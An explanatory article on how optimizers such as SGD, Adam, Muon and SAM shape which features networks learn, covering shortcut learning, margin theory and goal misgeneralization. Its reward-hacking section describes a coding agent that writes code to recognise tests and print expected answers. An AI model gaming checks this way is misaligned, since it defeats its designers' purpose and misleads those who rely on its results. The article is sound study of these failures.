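# Optimizer choice, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

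## How one set of training data can teach different rules

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable weights, and training adjusts them. Each training step measures the network's error on a few examples (the loss), computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (the gradient), and then changes the weights. The optimizer is the method for turning the gradient into weight changes. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the weights in proportion to the gradient of a small batch of data. Adam and its variant AdamW have long been the default for large networks, and developers of large language models have recently begun to replace them with a newer optimizer, Muon. Developers mostly choose among these for speed. But training examples often fit more than one rule equally well, and the optimizer may then influence which rule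 the network learns.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photos, and every cow in the training photos stands on grass while every camel stands on sand. The network can classify all of these photos correctly by using either the animal or the ground.

In a simplified version of this problem, each photo consists of two numbers, $x_a$ for the animal and $x_g$ for the ground, each +1 if it looks like a cow photo and −1 if it looks like a camel photo. The network outputs $a x_a + b x_g$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. On the training photos both numbers equal the correct label $y$, so the output is $(a+b)y$ and the loss depends only on the sum $a+b$. The weights (1, 0), which use only the animal, therefore have the same loss as (0, 1), which use only the ground, and as (½, ½), which use both equally. Adding any number of photos of the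 same kind would leave these losses equal, but adding a photo of a cow on a beach would not, because the output for that photo is $(a-b)y$, which is correct for the first pair of weights, wrong for the second, and zero for the third.

So the photos determine $a+b$ but not $a-b$. The value of $a-b$ depends instead on the starting weights, the network's architecture and the path the optimizer takes. Implicit bias is the usual name for a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

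Testing on held-back data, the standard check in machine learning, doesn't help here, because the held-back photos also show cows on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve that task: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A small fully connected network did well on new pictures from the same source, but its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved to other corners, so it had learned location. Only a test from outside the training distribution that breaks the link between shape and location could reveal that. A convolutional network could not have used location, because its design treats all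 image positions alike, so the optimizer is only one of several influences on the outcome.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem beyond toy examples, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. The same training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

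An agent can face the same ambiguity. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The rules "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on all of these levels. They lead to different behavior when the coin is somewhere else, and on those levels the agents generally ran past it.

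### Features and shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution and fails on data from outside it. Shortcut learning is what happens when a network ends up with such a rule. Much of the literature speaks of features instead of rules. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, give a formal version. Split an input into two parts, $x^c$ and $x^s$, and let $y$ be the label. The part $x^c$ is a core feature if its relation to the label stays the same when the data change:

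$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y).$$

The part $x^s$ is a spurious feature if the relation changes:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

On this definition, grass is spurious only relative to a particular test. If cows never left pasture, a grass detector would be a good cow detector. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) adds the condition that spurious features are simpler than the features they stand in for. This matters because networks often show a simplicity bias, meaning they learn simple or strong features first, sometimes to the exclusion of others, so a shortcut that was harder to learn than the intended feature would be much less of a worry.

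In most benchmark datasets, the correlation is strong but imperfect. For instance, Barsbey and colleagues used colored handwritten digits in which color and digit disagreed in 2.5% of the training images. A network that used color alone would get those images wrong, so the data contain some evidence against the shortcut. But a large network can use color for the other 97.5% and memorize the exceptions.

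Average accuracy hides this sort of failure. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) describes the Waterbirds dataset, which shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. Bird and background mostly match in the training images. If they matched in 95% of test images, a classifier that used only the background would score 95% overall and zero on the mismatched images. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and background it handles worst.

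### Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training reward was meant to teach. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, $R$, which is the reward the designers trained on, from the behavioral objective, $R'$, which is the reward the agent appears to optimize. In CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin, while $R'$ rewards getting to the right.

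A definition of goal misgeneralization needs a test for competence, because an agent that acts incompetently also earns little reward. The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of the agent's recorded behavior: a mixture of goal-seeking agents, each maximizing some reward function, and a mixture of "devices", which are fixed policies without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward in the new environment is low and the first explanation makes the behavior more probable than the second does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. It requires that the model could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra tuning, and that its behavior is consistent with some other goal. Neither definition requires the network to contain an internal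 representation of a goal.

An experiment that Shah and colleagues discuss shows the difference between goal misgeneralization and an ordinary loss of capability. An agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot was already visiting them in that order. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the new bot, skilfully avoiding obstacles and collecting negative reward the whole way. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent could earn it only by visiting the spheres in the right order, but in training, following the bot happened to achieve that.

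Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, and it requires a flawed reward. For example, an agent rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests can write code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formalized the idea with two reward functions, a true one and an imperfect proxy that the agent optimizes. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very hard to meet. If the agent may adopt any policy, including randomized ones, a pair of reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them is constant and therefore gives an agent nothing to learn from.

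Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so the label alone doesn't pick out the bad cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold by comparing the agent with a base policy, for example typical human driving in the case of a driving agent. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ that has been optimizing the proxy satisfies

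$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

that is, when optimization has left the agent worse by the true standard than the base policy.

A quick way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behavior with the reward function from training. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores low. The coding agent that prints memorized answers scores high. (The failures can also combine, if an agent learns a hack in training and then keeps trying it where it no longer pays.)

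In CoinRun, two goals earn the same training reward, so a small bias in the optimizer might be enough to determine which one the agent learns. When a reward is hackable, however, the hack can score higher than the intended behavior. Any optimizer that is good at raising reward will then tend toward the hack once the agent has stumbled on it. The optimizer might still affect how soon that happens, or whether it happens within a given training run.

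### The four update rules

Write $W$ for one matrix of weights, $G$ for the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to $W$, and $\eta$ (eta) for the learning rate, a small positive number that scales every step. An arrow means "replace by". SGD is then

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G.$$

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient ($M$) and one of its squared gradient ($Q$):

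$$M \leftarrow \beta_1 M + (1-\beta_1)\,G, \qquad Q \leftarrow \beta_2 Q + (1-\beta_2)\,G^2.$$

The squaring is entry by entry, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (by default 0.9 and 0.999) set how slowly the averages forget. Both averages start at zero and so come out too small at first. Adam corrects for this at step $t$ by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat M$ and $\hat Q$. The update is

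$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat Q}+\epsilon},$$

again entry by entry, with a tiny $\epsilon$ (epsilon) to prevent division by zero. At the very first step $\hat M$ is simply $G$ and $\sqrt{\hat Q}$ is the absolute value of $G$, so each weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$ in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign. Later steps depend on the history of the gradients, but the step size stays roughly bounded by $\eta$, and multiplying every gradient by a constant has practically no effect. AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at each step, replacing $W$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)W$ before it applies the Adam update. The number $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight decay.

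Muon treats the weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. In the notation of Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, it first averages the gradient, $M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)G$, with $\beta$ again setting how slowly the average forgets. It then factors the result by singular value decomposition:

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}.$$

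The decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern pairs one direction in the layer's input (a column of $V$) with one direction in its output (a column of $U$). The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the patterns' strengths, called singular values. Leaving $\Sigma$ out sets every nonzero strength to one.

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, changes the place where the program computes the gradient. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss, so each SAM step begins by going uphill:

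$$\tilde w = w + \rho\, \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(\tilde w).$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the network's weights, $g$ the gradient at $w$, $\lVert g\rVert$ its length, $\rho$ (rho) the size of the neighborhood, and $\nabla L(\tilde w)$ the gradient of the loss $L$ at the nearby point $\tilde w$. With a single positive weight and the loss $\tfrac12 c w^2$, the ordinary gradient is $cw$ and the SAM gradient is $cw + c\rho$. The extra term $c\rho$ grows with the curvature $c$, so SAM steers away from narrow valleys. Each step takes two gradient computations, so Foret and colleagues let the runs without SAM train for twice as long in their comparisons. They combined SAM with SGD, but other optimizers can use its gradient too.

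Reinforcement learning adds a step that turns rewards into a loss. Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization for this step when training their agents. Despite its name, it is not an optimizer in the sense used here, because an optimizer still has to apply the resulting gradient.

### One gradient under three rules

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its gradient at the first step has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The gradient's singular values are $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt5$, about 6.71 and 2.24. The pattern with the larger singular value responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the weaker pattern responds to their difference.

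| Rule | Rows of the update, before scaling by −η | Singular values | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 6.71 and 2.24 | 3 |
| Sign update (Adam's first step) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.62 and 0.62 | about 2.6 |
| Muon, ideal form | (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

SGD carries the 3-to-1 imbalance into the weights. The sign update evens out the individual entries, which here only modestly changes the ratio between the patterns. Muon removes the imbalance entirely. It also changes the top-right weight, which SGD and Adam don't change at this step because its gradient is zero.

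Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) showed in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that, without the running averages, each of the three updates is the steepest way downhill under a different measure of step size. For SGD, the measure is the ordinary length of the step. For the sign update, it is the largest change to any single weight, and for Muon's ideal update, it is the largest singular value of the change. They also proved that $UV^{\top}$ is the closest matrix to the gradient among those whose singular values all equal one.

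The ratio matters for feature learning because the gradient's singular values reflect patterns in the data. In a linear layer, the gradient is the sum over the batch of each example's output error times its input, so a large singular value corresponds to a pattern that many examples share, or one that is large in each. If one such pattern comes from the animal and another from the ground, SGD learns the stronger one faster, while Muon initially learns both at the same rate. This difference can help or hurt generalization, depending on which pattern is the shortcut.

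In practice, Muon only approximates the result in the table, because an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Implementations instead use a few rounds of a polynomial formula called the Newton–Schulz iteration. PyTorch's *Muon*, part of a widely used software library, runs five rounds by default. On the example matrix, its default coefficients produce singular values of about 0.75 and 1.13, and the larger value belongs to the pattern that was originally weaker. Papers that prove theorems about Muon often study spectral gradient descent instead, which uses the exact decomposition and no averaging. The PyTorch documentation also restricts Muon to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends a standard optimizer such as AdamW for the rest, including embeddings and biases, so a network described as "trained with Muon" is normally trained with two optimizers.

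SAM has no row in the table because its step depends on a second gradient, which can't be worked out from the first. If the network had no other weights and $\rho$ were 0.05, which Foret and colleagues found to be a solid default, SAM would first add a matrix with rows (0.021, 0) and (0.028, 0.035) to the weights, then compute the gradient again at the new weights.

### The optimizer and its settings

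An optimizer's settings also affect the result. The learning rate scales the steps, and a schedule usually raises it at the start of training and lowers it toward the end. The batch size determines how noisy the gradient is. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero. In AdamW, its strength per step is the learning rate times the decay coefficient, $\eta\lambda$, so changing the learning rate also changes the decay.

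This makes comparing optimizers at the same settings much less fair than it sounds. In the example above, at a shared learning rate of 0.01, the SGD step has length 0.071, the sign step 0.017 and the Muon step 0.014. A difference in what the networks learn could come entirely from these step sizes, which differ by up to fivefold, rather than from the shape of the update. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) concluded that the range of settings researchers search may be the single most important factor behind published rankings of optimizers, and they reversed some rankings by changing the range. Some optimizers also contain others as special cases. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly constant and Adam becomes SGD with an averaged gradient, so a sufficiently thorough search should never find Adam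 worse than SGD.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how large such an artifact can be by comparing ordinary Muon with a variant that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. At one shared setting, the variant won by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, the gap on the smallest models was 0.0026, so more than 90% of the advantage had come from the settings. The variant still won on all four random seeds. These were tiny models, with at most 15 million active weights, and the study measured prediction quality, not reliance on shortcuts. But settings can also change reliance on shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues found that, with the same optimizer, raising the learning rate alone made networks rely less on spurious features.

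## The case for treating the optimizer as a design choice

Developers usually compare optimizers by how fast they reduce the loss. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trace this habit to convex optimization. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every reasonable optimizer reaches the bottom and only the speed differs. A neural network's loss has many separate low points, or minima. Early in training, the weights can jump from near one minimum to near another, and the optimizer's steps influence where they settle. Two optimizers can therefore start from the same weights and reach an equally low loss, yet produce networks that behave differently.

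The argument depends on the loss having several minima, which is possible even when the loss is convex. With a squared-error loss, the cow-and-camel example is convex, and every pair of weights with $a+b=1$ is a minimum. In real networks, different optimizers can reach minima with different shapes. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a version of L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the loss's curvature from past gradients. SGD reached flatter minima with lower barriers between them, and its networks generalized better.

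Pascanu and colleagues conclude that developers should choose, or build, optimizers for the properties they want in the trained network. They also think discussions of what a network can learn focus too much on its architecture. The architecture determines which functions the network could express, but the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach. This matters most for large pretrained models, because a developer who fine-tunes one can't easily change its architecture but can change the optimizer.

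One of their examples is sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero and a developer can delete them with little effect on the network's performance. An optimizer could encourage this by multiplying each weight's gradient by $|w|^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ positive. If $\beta = 1$, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small. An existing method, Powerpropagation, does this by changing how the network represents its weights, and Pascanu and colleagues point out that changing the optimizer would have the same effect. Training becomes slower and harder to tune, which they accept in exchange for a sparser network.

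They raise the objection that, given this equivalence, developers could change the representation of the weights instead of the optimizer. They answer that some properties may be easier to get one way than the other. They also consider the objection that developers shouldn't favor any solutions in advance and should rely on the data alone. They reply that every training setup already favors some solutions, whether or not anyone chose which. That seems right for data like the cow photos, which fit both rules, but it doesn't establish which optimizer favors the right one.

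### Experiments on forgetting

Pascanu and colleagues illustrate their position with small experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They compare SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, which rescales whole directions of a weight matrix, whereas AdamW rescales only individual weights. Shampoo does this by accumulating the products $GG^{\top}$ and $G^{\top}G$ of the gradient matrix $G$ with its transpose. Bernstein and Newhouse showed that without this accumulation, Shampoo's update is exactly $UV^{\top}$, the ideal form of Muon's update. Shampoo is therefore the closest optimizer to Muon in these experiments.

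In the first experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned three tasks in a row. Each task used the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each of the three optimizers separately and gave them all the same starting weights in each of ten repetitions. After the third task, the network trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across all three. Because training on each task stopped according to that task's test error, the researchers attribute the advantage to less forgetting of the earlier tasks. The Shampoo network's hidden activations also varied along fewer directions. The researchers explain this by suggesting that SGD moves along many directions at once, overshoots and then corrects itself, which leaves traces in parts of the representation that weren't needed for the task.

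The second experiment compared only Adam and Shampoo. Each trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the digits 0 and 1, then for one epoch on 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier digits. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't close the gap. The network's internal features for different digits were also more alike with Adam than with Shampoo.

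These results are decent evidence that an optimizer can change what a network retains and how it represents its inputs. They aren't evidence about shortcuts, because neither experiment had a spurious feature that was predictive in training but not in the test. It's also unclear how Shampoo's more compact representation would affect a shortcut, since a network that uses fewer directions might drop the shortcut or keep only the shortcut.

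### Norms and margins

The theory of margins gives a more direct link between optimizers and features. A linear classifier with weights $w$ assigns an input $x$ the score $w\cdot x$ and predicts the label $y$ (+1 or −1) from the score's sign. The training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. On such data, the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, has no minimum at finite weights, because doubling weights that classify everything correctly always lowers it. So the weights keep growing during training, but the predictions depend only on their direction.

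A maximum-margin solution is a direction that makes the worst training example as safe as possible for a given size of the weights:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert \le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w\cdot x_i).$$

The answer depends on the norm $\lVert w\rVert$ used to measure the size of the weights. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared weights. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute weight.

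Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the direction of the L2 maximum-margin solution. Their theorem assumes separable data, a linear model without an intercept, and a logistic or similar loss without weight decay. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the result holds for any starting weights if the learning rate is small enough. Convergence is very slow because the direction improves only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

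Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam converges to the maximum L-infinity margin. They also assume separable data and a linear model with a logistic or exponential loss. Each step must use the gradient of the whole training set, and the learning rate must shrink toward zero slowly enough that its values still sum to infinity. The proof requires $\beta_1$ to be no larger than $\beta_2$, every weight's gradient to start nonzero, and $\epsilon$ to be zero. The last condition matters because the gradients eventually become smaller than any fixed $\epsilon$, after which Adam behaves like gradient descent and moves toward the L2 solution. Zhang and colleagues argue that practical training rarely lasts that long, so the theory without $\epsilon$ describes it better.

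The norms differ because gradient descent is steepest descent under the L2 norm, while Adam without its moving averages is steepest descent under the L-infinity norm. Gradient descent therefore moves weights with small gradients only a little. The L-infinity norm of a step depends only on the largest change to any weight, so all the other weights can move equally far without increasing it. Late in training, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the loss, and repeated steps of either kind raise those scores as much as possible for a given step size in the corresponding norm.

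### One strong feature against four weak ones

A single training example shows how this affects shortcuts. Its label is +1 and its features are (3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first feature is a shortcut of strength 3, and the other four are core features of strength 1.

When the weights start at zero, every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1, 1, 1, 1). Gradient descent therefore keeps the weights in those proportions, which is the L2 maximum-margin direction. Adam (with $\epsilon = 0$) divides each weight's averaged gradient by that weight's typical gradient size. This cancels the factor of 3, so the weights stay in the proportions (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is the L-infinity maximum-margin direction.

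If the shortcut's sign flips and the core features stay the same, the correct label is still +1. The L2 weights give the new example a score of $-9+4=-5$, which is wrong. The L-infinity weights give it $-3+4=+1$, which is right, so in this case Adam protects against the shortcut.

But nothing in the training example marks the strong feature as the shortcut. If it is instead the core feature and the four weak ones are shortcuts, flipping the weak features gives $9-4=+5$ under the L2 weights and $3-4=-1$ under the L-infinity weights, so gradient descent is now right and Adam is wrong.

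| Example to classify (correct label +1) | L2 weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | L-infinity weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training example | +13 | +7 |
| Strong feature flipped | −5 | +1 |
| Four weak features flipped | +5 | −1 |

The optimizer matters in both cases, but the better choice depends on which features are spurious, and the training data don't contain that information. Experiments on spurious features have also had mixed results. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with Adam than with SGD, while Dragutinović and colleagues found a setting that favors optimizers with a simplicity bias.

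Whether the optimizer matters in this example depends on the number and strength of the features. With one feature of strength $s$ and $k$ features of strength 1, flipping the strong feature gives a score of $k-s^2$ under the L2 weights and $k-s$ under the L-infinity weights. The two classifiers disagree only if $k$ lies between $s$ and $s^2$. For $s=3$, that means four to eight weak features. With two weak features, both classifiers follow the strong one, and with ten, both follow the weak ones, so switching optimizers would not change the prediction in either case.

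Rescaling the inputs can matter as much as the optimizer. If a developer divides the first feature by 3 before training, the example becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and gradient descent and Adam learn the same weights. Both trained models then score +3 when the first feature flips and −3 when the other four do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about an optimizer's implicit bias is incomplete without the model's parameterization and normalization.

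Muon gives the same weights as gradient descent in this example. A classifier with a single output has a weight matrix with only one row, so its gradient has only one singular value. Muon sets that value to one, which divides the gradient by its length. Muon can even out the strengths of different patterns only when a matrix has several, so this example can't show how it treats shortcuts in a hidden layer.

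### How far the margin results reach

Real training uses small batches, and this can undo the result for Adam. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step. Its denominator then averages the squared gradients of individual examples, which can be large even where the gradients cancel out over the whole dataset. They constructed datasets in which all the features of an example have the same absolute size, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). On such data, every weight has the same denominator, so Adam's usual rescaling of one weight relative to another disappears, and they proved that it converges to the L2 solution. On ten random points with 50 features each, one-example Adam also missed the L-infinity solution and ended up nearer the L2 one. SGD keeps its L2 bias at any batch size. (The five-feature example escapes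 this problem because it has only one training point.)

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with several layers whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights and changes smoothly with them. If the learning rate decays fast enough, and the direction of the weights converges with every training example correctly classified, Adam tends to maximize an L-infinity margin. Under the same assumptions, Muon tends to maximize a margin that measures the weights by the largest singular value in any weight matrix. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the other weights, the margin uses a norm that combines both measures and depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. A developer who changes only that ratio therefore changes which margin training tends to maximize.

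Their theorems guarantee only that the limit meets the local conditions for a maximum, so its margin may not be the largest possible. They tested the theory by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images until the loss fell to $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, the sign-based methods reached the largest L-infinity margins, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. The same pattern appeared with ReLU, a very common activation function that isn't smooth and that the main theorems don't cover.

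A larger margin in some norm doesn't predict shortcut learning, because in a deep network the norm applies to weights, and one input feature may affect thousands of them. Gronich and Vardi leave open when an informed choice of optimizer would improve generalization. Large language models also don't meet the theory's assumptions, because the same opening words can have many continuations, so the data aren't separable, and because weight decay stops the weights from growing forever.

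### The early case against adaptive methods

The worry that Adam favors the wrong features is older than these theorems. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's step by its past gradients, give "undue influence to spurious features". One of their lemmas covers the five-feature example with squared-error loss, and they used that lemma to build a problem on which adaptive methods fail badly.

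In this problem, every example has one feature equal to its label $y$ and two features that always equal 1. It also has features that occur in no other example, one if the label is +1 and five if it is −1. If the training set has more positive than negative examples and the weights start at zero, an adaptive optimizer gives every feature in the training set a weight of the same absolute size. A new example's unique features still have zero weight, so its score is proportional to $y+2$, which is positive for both labels, and the classifier labels every new example positive. SGD classifies new examples correctly. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, it ends with a weight of about 0.97 on the informative feature and about 0.01 on each constant one.

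Wilson and colleagues use "spurious" differently from the shortcut literature. The useless features they describe cause errors on new examples from the same distribution, so the failure is closer to ordinary overfitting.

They also trained networks on four image and language tasks and found that SGD, with or without momentum, did better on unseen data than the adaptive methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, against 9.60% for the best adaptive method, RMSProp (a predecessor of Adam). They tuned the initial learning rate and its decay for each optimizer but left the other settings at their defaults.

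That last choice mattered. Choi and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR-10 gap with the original code, but when they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, the gap nearly disappeared. In their own setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to make the optimizers' test errors equal within the error bars.

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, mapped the same comparison over a wide range of learning rates and values of $\epsilon$. SGD with momentum beat Adam over a large middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better at rates below about 0.001. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation and $\epsilon$ almost none. However, Bell and colleagues tried no $\epsilon$ above 0.0001, and Choi and colleagues sometimes needed far larger values, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two papers. Bell and colleagues also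 compared the optimizers at shared learning rates rather than at each one's best. They concluded that the choice of optimizer may matter little for test error if the learning rate is suitable.

The claim that adaptive methods generalize worse no longer holds as a general rule. But networks with equal test error may have learned different things, because a shortcut still works on ordinary test data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which studies financial time series, observes that much of the literature comparing optimizers focuses on cases where the choice changes test error. Choi and colleagues' argument that a sufficiently tuned Adam should never do worse than SGD applies to any measure of performance, but only if the developer tunes for that measure. If a developer tunes both optimizers until their average accuracy matches, their worst-group accuracy may still differ.

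## The case that Adam, Muon and SAM reduce reliance on shortcuts

The case for Adam, Muon and SAM is that each reduces, in a different way, SGD's bias toward learning the simplest feature first, so a network trained with them should learn more of the available features and depend less on any one of them. A few research groups have compared optimizers directly on examples where a shortcut fails. There is fairly good evidence that networks trained with these optimizers learn more features, but weaker evidence that they then rely less on the shortcut. For SAM and Muon, the evidence of reduced reliance is mostly indirect.

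### Why sign updates use a second feature

Vasudeva and colleagues analyzed a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron $k$ has weights $w_k$ and outputs $w_k\cdot x$ if that is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU activation). The network adds up these outputs with fixed signs $a_k = \pm 1$:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k \max(0,\, w_k\cdot x).$$

Each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the data form three Gaussian clusters. In one of the paper's settings, the examples labeled −1 form a cluster centered at (−0.375, 0), and the examples labeled +1 split evenly between clusters centered at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Every cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction.

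The sign of $x_1$ alone gives a good rule with a straight boundary. $x_2$ is also informative, since a value far from zero in either direction suggests the label +1, but a straight boundary can't use that. The best possible rule has a bent boundary and predicts +1 roughly when $2x_1 + |x_2|$ is positive.

The rule the network learns depends on the direction its neurons turn during training. The analysis uses the loss $-y f(x)$, averaged over infinitely many examples. Each example that activates a neuron with $a_k=+1$ pulls that neuron's weights in the direction $yx$. All three clouds pull such a neuron to the right, toward larger $x_1$. The upper and lower clouds also pull it in opposite vertical directions, but these pulls mostly cancel if the neuron is active on both.

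Nearly all of the upper cloud and about 86% of the lower cloud activate a neuron with $a_k=+1$ that points 20 degrees above the horizontal. The paper's formula gives an average pull of about (0.110, 0.012) on this neuron. Gradient descent adds a multiple of that vector, which points only 6 degrees above the horizontal, so the neuron turns downward. More of the lower cloud then activates it, and the vertical pull shrinks further. In the end every neuron points directly right or left, so the network's prediction depends only on $x_1$.

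A sign update replaces the pull (0.110, 0.012) by (1, 1), so the weak vertical part counts as much as the strong horizontal part, as in the earlier example with five features. The neuron turns up toward 45 degrees, where both parts of the pull are still positive, and stays there. Neurons that start out pointing downward end up along (1, −1). For neurons with $a_k=-1$, the vertical sign flips at every step, so they settle on (−1, 0). A wide network of these neurons predicts +1 when $3x_1+|x_2|$ is positive, which is close to the best rule, though its boundary doesn't bend quite enough. For instance, it correctly classifies the point (−0.05, 0.3), which probably belongs to the upper cloud and which gradient descent gets wrong.

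The proofs assume infinite data, fixed output signs and clouds that are far enough apart relative to their spread. Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, and "Adam" means the sign update, without running averages. The proofs also use an unusual loss, $-yf(x)$, under which an example keeps the same weight in the gradient even once the network classifies it easily, whereas the standard logistic loss gradually shifts weight to examples near the boundary.

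Vasudeva and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions in experiments with 5,000 examples, the logistic loss and Adam with its running averages. Adam's boundary was still clearly more bent than gradient descent's, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 examples than with the full dataset, which fits Baek and colleagues' finding that small batches can weaken Adam's rescaling. A separate theorem covers Adam with running averages on data without noise. For clouds in the proportions above, its formulas imply that about 30% of the neurons use $x_2$ under Adam, compared with about 15% under gradient descent.

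Both numbers keep their relation to the label, so neither is a shortcut here. The result is about how many features the network uses, and using more of them protects the network only if $x_1$ is the one that later stops predicting the label.

### A proof with a real shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a spurious feature to the data and uses the logistic loss. Each input is a list of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. The third bit, the spurious feature, equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining bits are random. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone is informative about the label, so the network has to combine them, whereas it can use $x_3$ directly.

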